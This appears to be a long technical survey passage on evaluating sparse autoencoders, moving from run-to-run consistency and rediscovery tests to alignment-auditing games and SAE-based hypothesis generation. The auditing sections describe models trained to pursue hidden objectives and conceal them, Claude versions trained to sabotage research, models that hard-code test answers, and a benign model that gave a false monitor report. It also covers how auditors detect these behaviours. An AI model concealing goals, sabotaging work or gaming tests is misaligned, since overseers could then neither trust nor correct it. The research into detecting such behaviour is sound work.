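SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different dictionaries. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose as evidence of this, and they measured the effect on four small models of images and text. They paired each direction from one run with a partner from another run and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. Their own method, which finds the latent values for each input by repeated optimisation instead of a single pass through an encoder, averaged 0.84. That was 17.6% above the average for six SAE designs, which was therefore about 0.71.

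Results vary widely around the average. In dictionaries of 12,288 latents trained on the image model CLIP, about 9,000 of the new method's latents had close counterparts in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard ReLU SAE. This suggests that someone searching one ReLU dictionary for unexpected concepts would mostly have read latents that another run would not have produced.

Tests on known concepts hardly measure whether a method learns the same concepts on each training run. Choi and colleagues ran their dictionaries on the 113 labelled tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, using a probe on the five best latents. On activations from Pythia-160M, the consistent method had a mean AUC of 0.78 and a TopK SAE had 0.80. This is probably because the tasks cover common concepts, which most runs find, while the runs differ in the rare ones. If so, two dictionaries could score the same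 on every labelled task and still give an auditor quite different sets of unexpected concepts.

In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more with each other also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests that agreement between runs could serve as a check that needs no labels. They caution, though, that agreement alone doesn't establish that a dictionary is correct, since every run could share the same error.

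Disagreement between runs could give a rough estimate of recall, which nobody can measure directly. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If two runs each find 9,000 real concepts and share 6,000 of them, the same reasoning gives a total of $9{,}000 \times 9{,}000 / 6{,}000 = 13{,}500$, so each run has found two thirds. But the method assumes that every concept is equally easy to find. Both runs tend to find common concepts and miss rare ones, so the true total is probably larger and recall lower. Latents that appear in only one run may also not be real concepts, and counting them would make the estimated total too high and the estimated recall too low.

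### Rediscovery tests

A rediscovery test uses known concepts more directly than a comparison with a dense probe does, because it shows whether the SAE learned the concept on its own. Researchers train the SAE without labels, as they would in a real search, and then check whether its latents match concepts that people have labelled.

In November 2025 Beattie and colleagues ran such a test on images. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on activations from the image model DINOv3 for 100 million patches of ImageNet pictures. They then used ADE20K, a dataset in which people have labelled every region of each picture as a person, a toilet, a road and so on. For each class, they found the latent that best predicted it on ADE20K's training images and scored that latent on separate validation images.

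They compared SAEs with PCA and two other methods that need no labels: k-means, which sorts patches into clusters, and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF), which describes each patch as a sum of non-negative amounts of learned parts.

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes recovered | Purity of top 16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
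| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Standard ReLU SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

Average precision is high when a latent's highest-scoring patches belong to the class and few of the class's patches score low. A class counts as recovered if its best latent reaches an average precision of 0.3. Purity is the share of a latent's 16 highest-scoring patches that belong to the class. The last row shows a design that trains nested dictionaries together, so that the earliest latents have to work well without the later ones.

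SAEs were clearly better than PCA and k-means at recovering classes. These are the right baselines, since a supervised probe cannot produce candidate concepts. Still, the comparison has some weaknesses. Beattie and colleagues gave PCA at most 1,024 components, so the SAE had at least sixteen times as many candidates for each class. K-means had as many clusters as the SAE had latents, but it assigns each patch to a single cluster, which may be why its clusters were so pure yet covered so little of each class.

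Even the best SAE had no good latent for 42% of the classes, which are everyday objects in a standard collection. The result also depends heavily on the model that supplies the activations. With activations from another image model, Perception Encoder, instead of DINOv3, the share of classes recovered by the better SAE design fell to 9.2%. A rediscovery score for an SAE on one model therefore doesn't transfer to the next model an auditor examines.

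Another of their tests comes closer to a real search. Some butterflies of the species *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades working out how to tell them apart. The researchers trained SAEs on 24,800 photographs and ranked each latent by how well it separated the two species in a look-alike pair. Their score is

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

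where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of photographs of each species. $U$ counts the pairs of photographs, one of each species, in which the latent is stronger for the first, so $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the AUC. The researchers had labels for species but gave the method none for wing traits. In all three look-alike pairs, the top-ranked latent matched a trait that experts already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing. Of the top five latents, between 60% and 100% matched known traits.

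These judgements were reasonable but not independent, because a co-author who is an expert on the butterflies made them. A latent that picked out a real difference nobody had yet noticed would count as a miss, because it matched no known trait. So we can't tell whether the unmatched latents are useless or the most interesting ones. Beattie and colleagues are careful to present the work as a test of the method and claim no new biology.

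*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) uses finer labels and adds a test of whether a match is genuine. The study used bird photographs that people annotated with attributes such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes annotated with the objects in them. It matched each attribute to the latent, or group of up to three latents, that agreed best with the annotations. Groups did consistently better than single latents, which suggests that SAEs often split an attribute between several latents.

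They then had an image generator edit photographs so that only one thing changed, for instance turning a plain belly into a striped one. If a latent really tracks stripes, it should switch on. They measured the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute, minus the change in those matched to the removed one:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

For TopK SAEs on birds, agreement with annotations improved as dictionaries grew to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Many matches in the larger dictionaries therefore followed something that usually accompanies the attribute rather than the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe for each attribute as a ceiling. Every SAE scored well below the probes, and the researchers concluded, much as Nanda had, that the dictionaries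 recover only part of the available information as individual latents.

### Matches that arise by chance

Lucky matches are a problem even with hundreds of labelled examples. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 latents, none of which has anything to do with the concept, and treat them as independent. With $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative examples, the AUC of a useless latent averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

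$$s = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

The highest of 16,000 such values will on average be about four standard deviations above the mean.

| Examples | $s$ | Best AUC expected by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positive, 100 negative | 0.041 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 positive, 1,000 negative | 0.013 | 0.55 |

An AUC of 0.66 would look like a weak but real match. The formula assumes that no two examples get the same value, but most SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so many examples tie. For latents that are either on or off and are active on 5% of inputs, the best AUC by luck with 100 examples of each kind is closer to 0.56.

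Using separate data to choose the match and to score it removes this error. A latent that matched only by chance on one set of examples will average 0.5 on a fresh set. Beattie and colleagues chose matches on training images and scored them on validation images. Klotz and colleagues define their matching score so that each match is scored on the same annotations used to choose it. They found that untrained SAEs, with random weights, scored higher the more latents they had, so they subtracted the untrained score from the trained one at each size.

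Fresh data are not enough, however, because even a random latent reads the model's activations, which contain the concept. Suppose an activation has 1,024 entries, and that examples with and without the concept lie five standard deviations apart along the ideal direction, with equal noise in every direction. Among 16,000 random directions, the closest to the ideal one has a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with it. The two groups lie about 0.6 standard deviations apart along that direction, which gives an AUC of about 0.67. This score would persist on new data, because the model represents the concept and the labels were used to pick a direction that partly captures it. Measuring how much the SAE's training added therefore requires a control with a random dictionary of the same size.

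Klotz and colleagues ran that control, and trained SAEs passed it. Agreement with the annotations was clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the score on edited images fell to nearly zero. Some established measures failed the same check. A measure of similarity among the images that activate a latent hardly changed between trained, untrained and random conditions, and on another measure the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones.

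*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the study by Korznikov and colleagues that Chanin cited, was less favourable. It compared fully trained SAEs with controls in which the researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. When they used labels to choose the five best latents for a probe, the controls trailed the trained SAEs by only 3% to 8%. Another control, whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, preserved the model's predictions about as well as trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better, when reconstructions replaced the original activations.

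The two results are compatible. A half-frozen SAE still learns a good deal, so it is a much stronger baseline than an untrained one. The tasks also differ, because a probe on five latents can use labels to weight and combine them, while Klotz and colleagues mostly tested whether a latent activates when the attribute is present. A test depends less on the dictionary when the labels contribute more. Beattie and colleagues included no untrained SAE in their main comparison, so we don't know how many of the ADE20K classes a random dictionary of 16,384 latents would have recovered.

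### A concept left out of training

In ordinary rediscovery tests, the SAE's training data still contains the withheld concept. ImageNet, for example, includes many images of people. Also in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter test. They trained SAEs on activations from nine of the ten easily distinguished image classes in Imagenette, leaving out the tench, a freshwater fish.

They found that the tench was still partly detectable through combinations of latents learned from other classes, so a dictionary can hold some evidence of a concept that has no latent of its own. Combinations also helped when the tench was in the training data, where requiring five latents to be active together raised the F1 score from 0.446 to 0.768. On other kinds of unfamiliar images, they found that SAEs generally stayed inactive, but the ones that did this most strictly could become worse at detecting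 the classes they had trained on.

The test is easier than a real search in two ways. The image model that supplied the activations was trained on far more than nine classes, so only the SAE was trained without tench. The researchers also used labelled pictures of tench to choose which latents to combine. An investigator who didn't know that tench existed would have to notice, without such labels, that some combination of latents meant something.

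Such combinations exist in language models. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which two latents were both active in Gemma-2-2B, and found that a simple rule described about 31% of these overlaps well. For example, one latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting, and both were active on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other overlaps had no meaning, even though the two latents were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

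Searching combinations of latents also makes chance matches much more common. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs. If all the pairs were independent and unrelated to the concept, the best AUC expected by chance with 100 examples of each kind would be about 0.73, compared with 0.66 for single latents.

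## Tests that hide a concept for auditors to find

In a rediscovery test, researchers use labels to find the latent that matches a concept, which an auditor can't do. A planted-concept test removes that step. One party gives a model a hidden property, and another party has to find it without knowing what it is. The first party knows the answer, so it can score the result. The searchers have no labels for the property, so a supervised probe doesn't start with an advantage over an SAE. Researchers call a model with a planted property a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

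### The steps of a test

1. The planters choose a property, such as a habit of flattering users, and train a model to have it. They often train the model further not to admit to it.
2. They check that the model shows the property and that an unmodified copy doesn't.
3. They decide how much to tell the searchers.
4. They choose the searchers' tools, which may include conversation with the model, its training data, or its activations read through an SAE.
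5. The searchers work up to a fixed limit and then commit to an answer.
6. A person or language model that knows the property judges the answer. To measure what a tool adds, the planters compare searchers who have it with searchers who don't.

The third step varies widely. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours ranging from flattery to a secret geopolitical loyalty.

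| Test | What the searcher knows beforehand | Answer required |
|---|---|---|
| Secret gender | The model knows whether the user is male or female | One guess, male or female |
| Secret word | The model has a secret word | One guess at the word |
| Sabotage | Some of five models may be saboteurs | A verdict on each model |
| Hidden behaviours | The model has some planted behaviour | Ten written predictions |

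The gender test hardly measures discovery, since the auditor knows the question and could guess the answer correctly half the time. In the sabotage test, the auditor also knew which concept mattered and only lacked labelled examples of it. The searchers in the last test had to work out what sort of behaviour they were looking for, which is much closer to what SAEs' defenders have in mind.

### Earlier tests on image classifiers

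Researchers ran such tests on image classifiers before they ran them on chatbots. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on misleading cues they had added to the training images. They then tested whether explanation methods would reveal a cue to a user who did not know about it. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight the important parts of an image also sometimes indicated that a classifier relied on a misleading cue when it didn't.

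Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers, which are patterns that make a classifier give a wrong answer. They judged interpretability tools by whether the tools helped people discover the triggers. They also tested 16 highlighting tools on images that contained the trigger, and even under these easy conditions the tools often failed to pick it out.

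### The auditing game of 2025

Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known test on a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. They gave a model the objective of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and trained it to conceal that objective. Four human teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

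SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting the active latents. Another technique was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, on the theory that it had learned to keep the secret only as the assistant.

So people did use an SAE to find something that nobody had labelled for them. But semantic search, a much simpler method, also worked well. It looks through the training data for passages close in meaning to a query, and it needs no access to activations. In his exchange with Neel Nanda after the DeepMind post, Marks called it a good baseline in the game. He counted its success, too, mainly against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular, because other methods make training data easier to understand than researchers had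 realised.

Semantic search requires the training data, which outside auditors rarely have. It probably works best when the data describe or demonstrate the behaviour openly, as planted data tend to. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward signal that happened to favour creature words, so a search for documents about such a habit might have found none.

Another drawback of the game is that people can play it only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with agents, language models that can use tools on their own. Each agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent used the interpretability tools and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

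A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They found that both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. This is better evidence for interpretability tools than the human game, since it comes from many attempts. However, the researchers developed and tested the agents on the same game, and Anthropic warns that this may make the results unrepresentative.

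### Reading internals against reading outputs

One game with one hidden objective can't support general conclusions about tools, so researchers later built collections of models. Methods that read only a model's outputs mostly do better on these collections.

Cywiński and colleagues tested three types of secret: a word, the user's gender, and an encoded instruction in the prompt. A small language model acted as the auditor. As a baseline, it guessed the secret from a single question and answer, and the researchers measured how much each extra source of information helped. When they asked models about their secrets directly, the most effective approach was to begin the reply and let the model continue it, with success rates above 90% for gender and the encoded instruction.

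SAEs and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into word predictions, also beat the baseline on these two secrets, but by less. Almost no method worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, so its activations contain little information about it. The internal methods did better on ordinary questions whose answers depended on the secret. Even there, lists of individual words helped the auditor more than descriptions of SAE latents, which were too broad to identify a specific secret.

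The larger collection covers 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it. They then used a milder or a stronger form of training to stop the model from confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

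| Added to ordinary chat | Works on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with many generated prompts | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's turn, with many generated prompts | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Replies begun for the model, with many generated prompts | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing tool | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

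Tools that use model internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confession. The tools changed success by less than one percentage point on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. SAEs brought little benefit on any type of model.

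SAEs did help in one case, where models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. On one of the easier versions, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE had latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the output-only tools found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

In another case, the agent failed to use a relevant clue from the SAE. The planted behaviour was to pass impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into the code. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Even with a list of candidates from an SAE, someone has to see which one matters and guess what it implies about behaviour.

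These tests therefore measure a tool and its user together. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never used it. They also found that steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misconduct it had not been trained to commit, and the agent then followed these false leads. A more capable agent might learn more from the same SAE. The result may also understate what SAEs can do because the researchers used one that the company Goodfire had already released for the original Llama model. An SAE trained on the altered model might have had more relevant latents.

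### Traces that planting leaves behind

The favourable results for internal tools have a different problem, which is that training a model on a narrow subject can leave that subject active even when nobody has raised it. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secrets and made internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. The researchers then retrained the models with ten unrelated examples for every relevant one.

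In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe how a searcher can use such traces. The searcher lists the concepts that are active just before the model starts its reply and flags any that don't appear in the conversation. If the model is about to answer a question on gardening and "gold" is active, the secret word is probably "gold". The researchers say that similar strategies work on the models from the 2025 game.

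Behaviour that arises naturally may not be as easy to spot, because its cause is often something in the prompt, so the active concepts all look as though they belong there. Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs and two other tools that read activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games, on natural behaviours of two models. They asked an agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. Predicting the effect of a prompt change is a different task from naming a hidden behaviour, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that success on planted models carries over to natural behaviour.

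Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the way a quirk is planted affects how easy it is to read from the model. They planted three harmless quirks in small open models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even with the behaviour matched in this way, there was usually a large gap between the easiest and hardest models to read. The method closest to how developers train models, which blended the quirk into an existing stage of training, usually produced some of the hardest models to read.

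Quirks were even harder to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers. An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the imitators. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that Cywiński and colleagues used, did not reliably help. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

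The strongest results generally came from comparing the model with the planted concept to its unmodified original. Auditors of a new frontier model often have no such original. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but found so little valid signal that they left SAEs out of the main results.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking whether a model with a planted behaviour shows that behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still produces natural-looking outputs and activations. They tried this on models with planted demographic biases in medical reasoning, and found that these measurements tracked how well an investigating agent recovered the biases.

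Attempts to plant a behaviour can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 models from the *AuditBench* collection, with rules fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If an auditor reports that one of the other six seems normal, this is scored as a miss, though the auditor may not be far wrong.

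### Searchers who think like planters

The people who build these tests can hide only concepts that somebody has already thought of. All 14 behaviours in the collection from Sheshadri and colleagues can be described in one line of English, and most would appear on a long list of worries about chatbots, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalties. A growing concern for the dignity of inanimate objects is less likely to be on it. Of the four cases of "unknown", the tests mostly cover unsuspected concepts and perhaps a few unlisted ones. They leave out regularities without a name, because nobody could write the training data to plant one or judge whether an auditor's answer was right. Those are the concepts for which an SAE would have the clearest advantage over a list of guesses.

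This also means that knowing the earlier tests helps anyone taking the next one. A searcher who knew the 14 published behaviours and named ten of them at random for every model would have a 10/14, or 71%, chance of including the right one, which is better than the 58% achieved with the best tool. Nothing suggests that the agent in the original experiment did this, but a later investigator with the paper in its training data might, with or without an SAE. Tools could still be compared, but the high score from guessing would leave less room for any of them to show an improvement.

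Allowing ten predictions has a similar effect even if the searcher has never heard of the collection. Nine of them can be wrong without penalty, so a searcher does best by naming the most common worries along with whatever it has found.

### False alarms on clean models

Every model in that collection has a planted behaviour, so the success rate also doesn't measure how often a searcher would report a problem where nobody had planted one. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kind of information from the unmodified model. This information did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, except in one case, where the unmodified model could already partly decode the encoded instructions. This shows that the useful signal came from the training, but the control is only partial because an auditor who has to guess a gender cannot answer that the model has no secret.

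Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models in their test alongside three saboteurs, none of which they had trained to hide from audits. An automated tool held about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had up to two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that the saboteurs were trying to do harm, and less than 50% confident of this for each benign model.

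The benign models still raised suspicion. One had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, though the researchers had not trained it to do so. The automated tool alone identified only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the few damning ones. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. If they had behaved as well, the average scores would have been enough to identify every saboteur. The difficulty of such a test therefore depends on which benign models its designers choose.

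A small example with invented numbers shows how clean models can reverse a ranking. Two searchers each examine ten planted and ten clean models.

| Outcome | Searcher A | Searcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted model, right property reported | 8 | 6 |
| Planted model, wrong property reported | 2 | 1 |
| Planted model, nothing reported | 0 | 3 |
| Clean model, some property reported | 6 | 1 |
| Clean model, nothing reported | 4 | 9 |

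On the planted models alone, A wins by 80% to 60%. Now suppose the searchers go on to examine real models, a share $\pi$ of which hide something. Let $s$ be the share of planted models for which a searcher reports the right property, $w$ the share for which it reports a wrong one, and $f$ the share of clean models for which it reports anything. The share of its reports that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi (s + w) + (1-\pi) f}$$

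If 5% of real models hide something, the share of reports that are correct is $0.04/0.62$, or about 6%, for A and $0.03/0.13$, or about 23%, for B. Among 1,000 models, 50 of which hide something, A finds 40 and makes 620 reports, while B finds 30 and makes 130. A therefore makes 490 more reports to find ten more models, or 49 for each extra find. That may be worthwhile if a report takes ten minutes to check and missing a saboteur would be a disaster, but not if each report takes a week.

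It is also unclear what counts as a false alarm, because a clean model, one with no planted quirk, may still have quirks of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they did not remove existing quirks from the original Llama model, so an agent may find a real problem that nobody planted. The judge would mark that finding as wrong, just as the rediscovery test on butterflies counted any latent that matched no known trait as a miss.

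Two clean models are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. A searcher who wrongly flags half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Even with no false alarms, a test would need 29 clean models to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$.

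## Tests that score discovered concepts by what they predict

Researchers who plant concepts in a test for a method to find can include only concepts they have already thought of. They can avoid this limit when they have texts paired with an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline, and want to know which concepts are associated with it. They don't need to know the answer beforehand, because they can check whether any proposed concept predicts the outcome on held-out texts.

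### From headlines to hypotheses

The main experiment of this kind is the one on which Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs partly rests. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used data from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing headlines. Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article at random and counted the clicks. For each article, the researchers paired the headline that had the highest click rate with the one that had the lowest, and looked for concepts that distinguish winners from losers. Their method has five steps:

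1. They turn each headline into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, using an OpenAI model, and train small SAEs on these embeddings, with 288 latents in all. The latents therefore describe the headlines and not the internals of a model that someone wants to audit.
2. They subtract each latent's value on one headline of a pair from its value on the other, and fit a regression that predicts the winner from the differences. An L1 penalty sets most of the regression's weights to zero, and they adjust it until exactly 20 latents remain.
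3. For each of the 20, GPT-4o reads ten headlines that activate the latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes a concept that only the first group has. They repeat this three times and keep the description that best matches the latent on a sample of 200 texts.
4. They put the latents aside. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads about 4,400 held-out pairs and marks which headlines fit each description.
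5. A second regression predicts the winners from these marks. A concept counts as a discovery if its weight differs from zero with $p < 0.05/20 = 0.0025$.

Fifteen of the 20 concepts passed. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, as did those about embarrassing situations. Headlines that asked the reader a question or described something good for a community got fewer. The individual effects were small. No single concept had an AUC above 0.58, though all 20 together reached 0.69.

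### Comparisons with other methods

Movva and colleagues repeated the procedure on 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, with the star rating as the outcome, and on 114,000 excerpts from speeches in the US Congress of 2005–07, with the speaker's party as the outcome. They compared it with three other methods, allowing 20 concepts per method on each dataset. BERTopic is a topic model that clusters texts by subject. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name the network's units. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks for hypotheses, then asks for new ones based on the examples the first hypotheses got wrong.

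| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total significant, of 60 | Cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

The methods were closer when the researchers measured how well all 20 concepts together predicted the outcome. On speeches, for example, the SAE's concepts had an AUC of 0.70 and HypoGeniC's had 0.68. On reviews, HypoGeniC's concepts explained 78% of the variation in ratings and the SAE's explained 76%. But one of HypoGeniC's strongest concepts was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating.

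Three computational social science researchers, none of them authors, rated the significant concepts for headlines and speeches without seeing them grouped by method. By majority vote, they judged 24 of the SAE's 30 concepts helpful, 29 clear enough to apply to new texts, and 23 both. BERTopic, the next best method, had seven that were both. Concepts counted as helpful if the raters would want to explore them further when studying the dataset, which is a reasonable test of usefulness but not of novelty.

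The baselines had some handicaps. The two headlines in a pair are about the same article, which may be why BERTopic, which groups texts by subject, found only one significant concept there. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while the larger GPT-4o wrote the SAE's descriptions. But the researchers allowed each baseline up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own method, and gave HypoGeniC up to 20,000 examples, where its developers had used 200. They argue that prompting scales badly because a language model can take in only a few examples at a time and reasons poorly over them. Language models have become much better at both since GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show how a current model would do on the same task.

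They also compared their concepts with those from earlier research on the same data. For the speeches, economists had published 300 two- and three-word phrases that mark a speaker as Republican or Democrat. Counts of these phrases predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding the SAE's concepts raised it to 0.74. For the headlines, an earlier study had used a language model to produce five concepts, which people validated. These five had an AUC of 0.59, which rose to 0.70 when the SAE's 15 were added. All 15 stayed significant when the regression included the earlier five. The SAE's concepts therefore carried information that the earlier ones lacked, although adding 15 concepts to five would probably improve a prediction even if the new ones were no more insightful.

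In a test similar to the rediscovery tests, Movva and colleagues marked Wikipedia articles and congressional bills as positive if they belonged to any of several common categories. The methods had to recover the categories from this single label. With five categories of Wikipedia article, the SAE's concepts matched the true ones with a mean F1 score of 0.58, against 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other two methods. Two of the five concepts matched exactly, and the rest were too narrow or too broad, such as "New York State Route" for roads in the north-eastern United States. The researchers chose how specific the descriptions should be by looking at the dataset's categories. They say BERTopic needs a similar choice, but someone investigating an unknown concept would have no such categories to look at.

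### What the SAE contributes

In the most informative comparison, Movva and colleagues replaced only the SAE. They instead took the 20 candidates from the embedding's raw entries, its PCA components, or the 20 units of a small network trained to predict the outcome.

| Source of the 20 candidates | Significant, of 60 | Match between description and unit (F1) | Average predictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
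| SAE | 45 | 0.84 | 0.717 |
| Raw embedding entries | 30 | 0.55 | 0.706 |
| PCA | 23 | 0.55 | 0.697 |
| Network trained on the outcome | 27 | 0.64 | 0.699 |

Predictiveness hardly differs between the rows. The SAE's advantage is that its units are easier to describe accurately and overlap less, so it yields a longer list of separate concepts with about the same predictive power. This fits the results on known concepts, where SAE latents held no more information than the activations they came from.

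Some information was lost. On headlines, a regression on all the SAE's latents had an AUC 0.08 lower than a regression on the original embeddings, and this kind of loss also hurts SAE probes. On reviews, the main loss came from replacing the latents' values with yes-or-no marks for the described concepts. On speeches, it came from keeping only 20 of the 4,096 latents.

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might suit this work better than steering. In the classic topic model, a document is a mixture of topics, and each topic makes certain words more likely. Girrbach and Akata replace words with directions, so that an embedding $D$ is a sum of topic directions $W$ with strengths $a$, plus random noise. If the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and a larger total strength is exponentially less likely at rate $\beta$,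 the most probable strengths are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa\rVert_2^2 + \beta\lVert a\rVert_1$$

Multiplied by $2\sigma^2$, this is the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. They conclude that latents are themes that combine to account for a text, and that we shouldn't expect a single latent to work as a control for steering. They also report that topics built from SAEs were more coherent than those of strong baselines, and they used these topics to trace how themes in Japanese woodblock prints changed over time. However, the same loss would follow if the directions were separate mechanisms inside a model, so the derivation shows that an SAE can serve as a topic model but not that its latents are only themes.

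### Why an unreliable latent does less harm

Peng and colleagues argue that fresh annotations make up for a latent's errors. For example, suppose 10% of headlines mention a protest, and 60% of these are popular, compared with 50% of the others. Suppose also that a latent is active on only half of the protest headlines, and that a fifth of the headlines that activate it are about something else. Then 58% of the headlines that activate it are popular, compared with about 50.5% of the rest, a gap of 7.5 points instead of the true 10. With enough headlines, the regression will still detect this gap. If the latent is then described as "mentions a protest", the annotations recover the full 10 points.

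This assumes that the protest headlines the latent misses are as popular as the ones it catches. Movva and colleagues proved a bound for the worst case. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active and $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text has the described concept, and let $S$ be the gap in the average outcome between texts with and without either one. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$\lvert S(\hat Z) - S(Z)\rvert \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

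Here precision and recall measure how well the description predicts when the latent is active. In the example, the right-hand side is $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, far larger than the gap itself. Even if precision and recall were both 0.9, the right-hand side would be about 0.11, and the gaps for the 15 significant headline concepts ranged from 0.09 to 0.26. So the theorem explains why accurate descriptions matter, but it guarantees little at the accuracy that descriptions of real latents reach.

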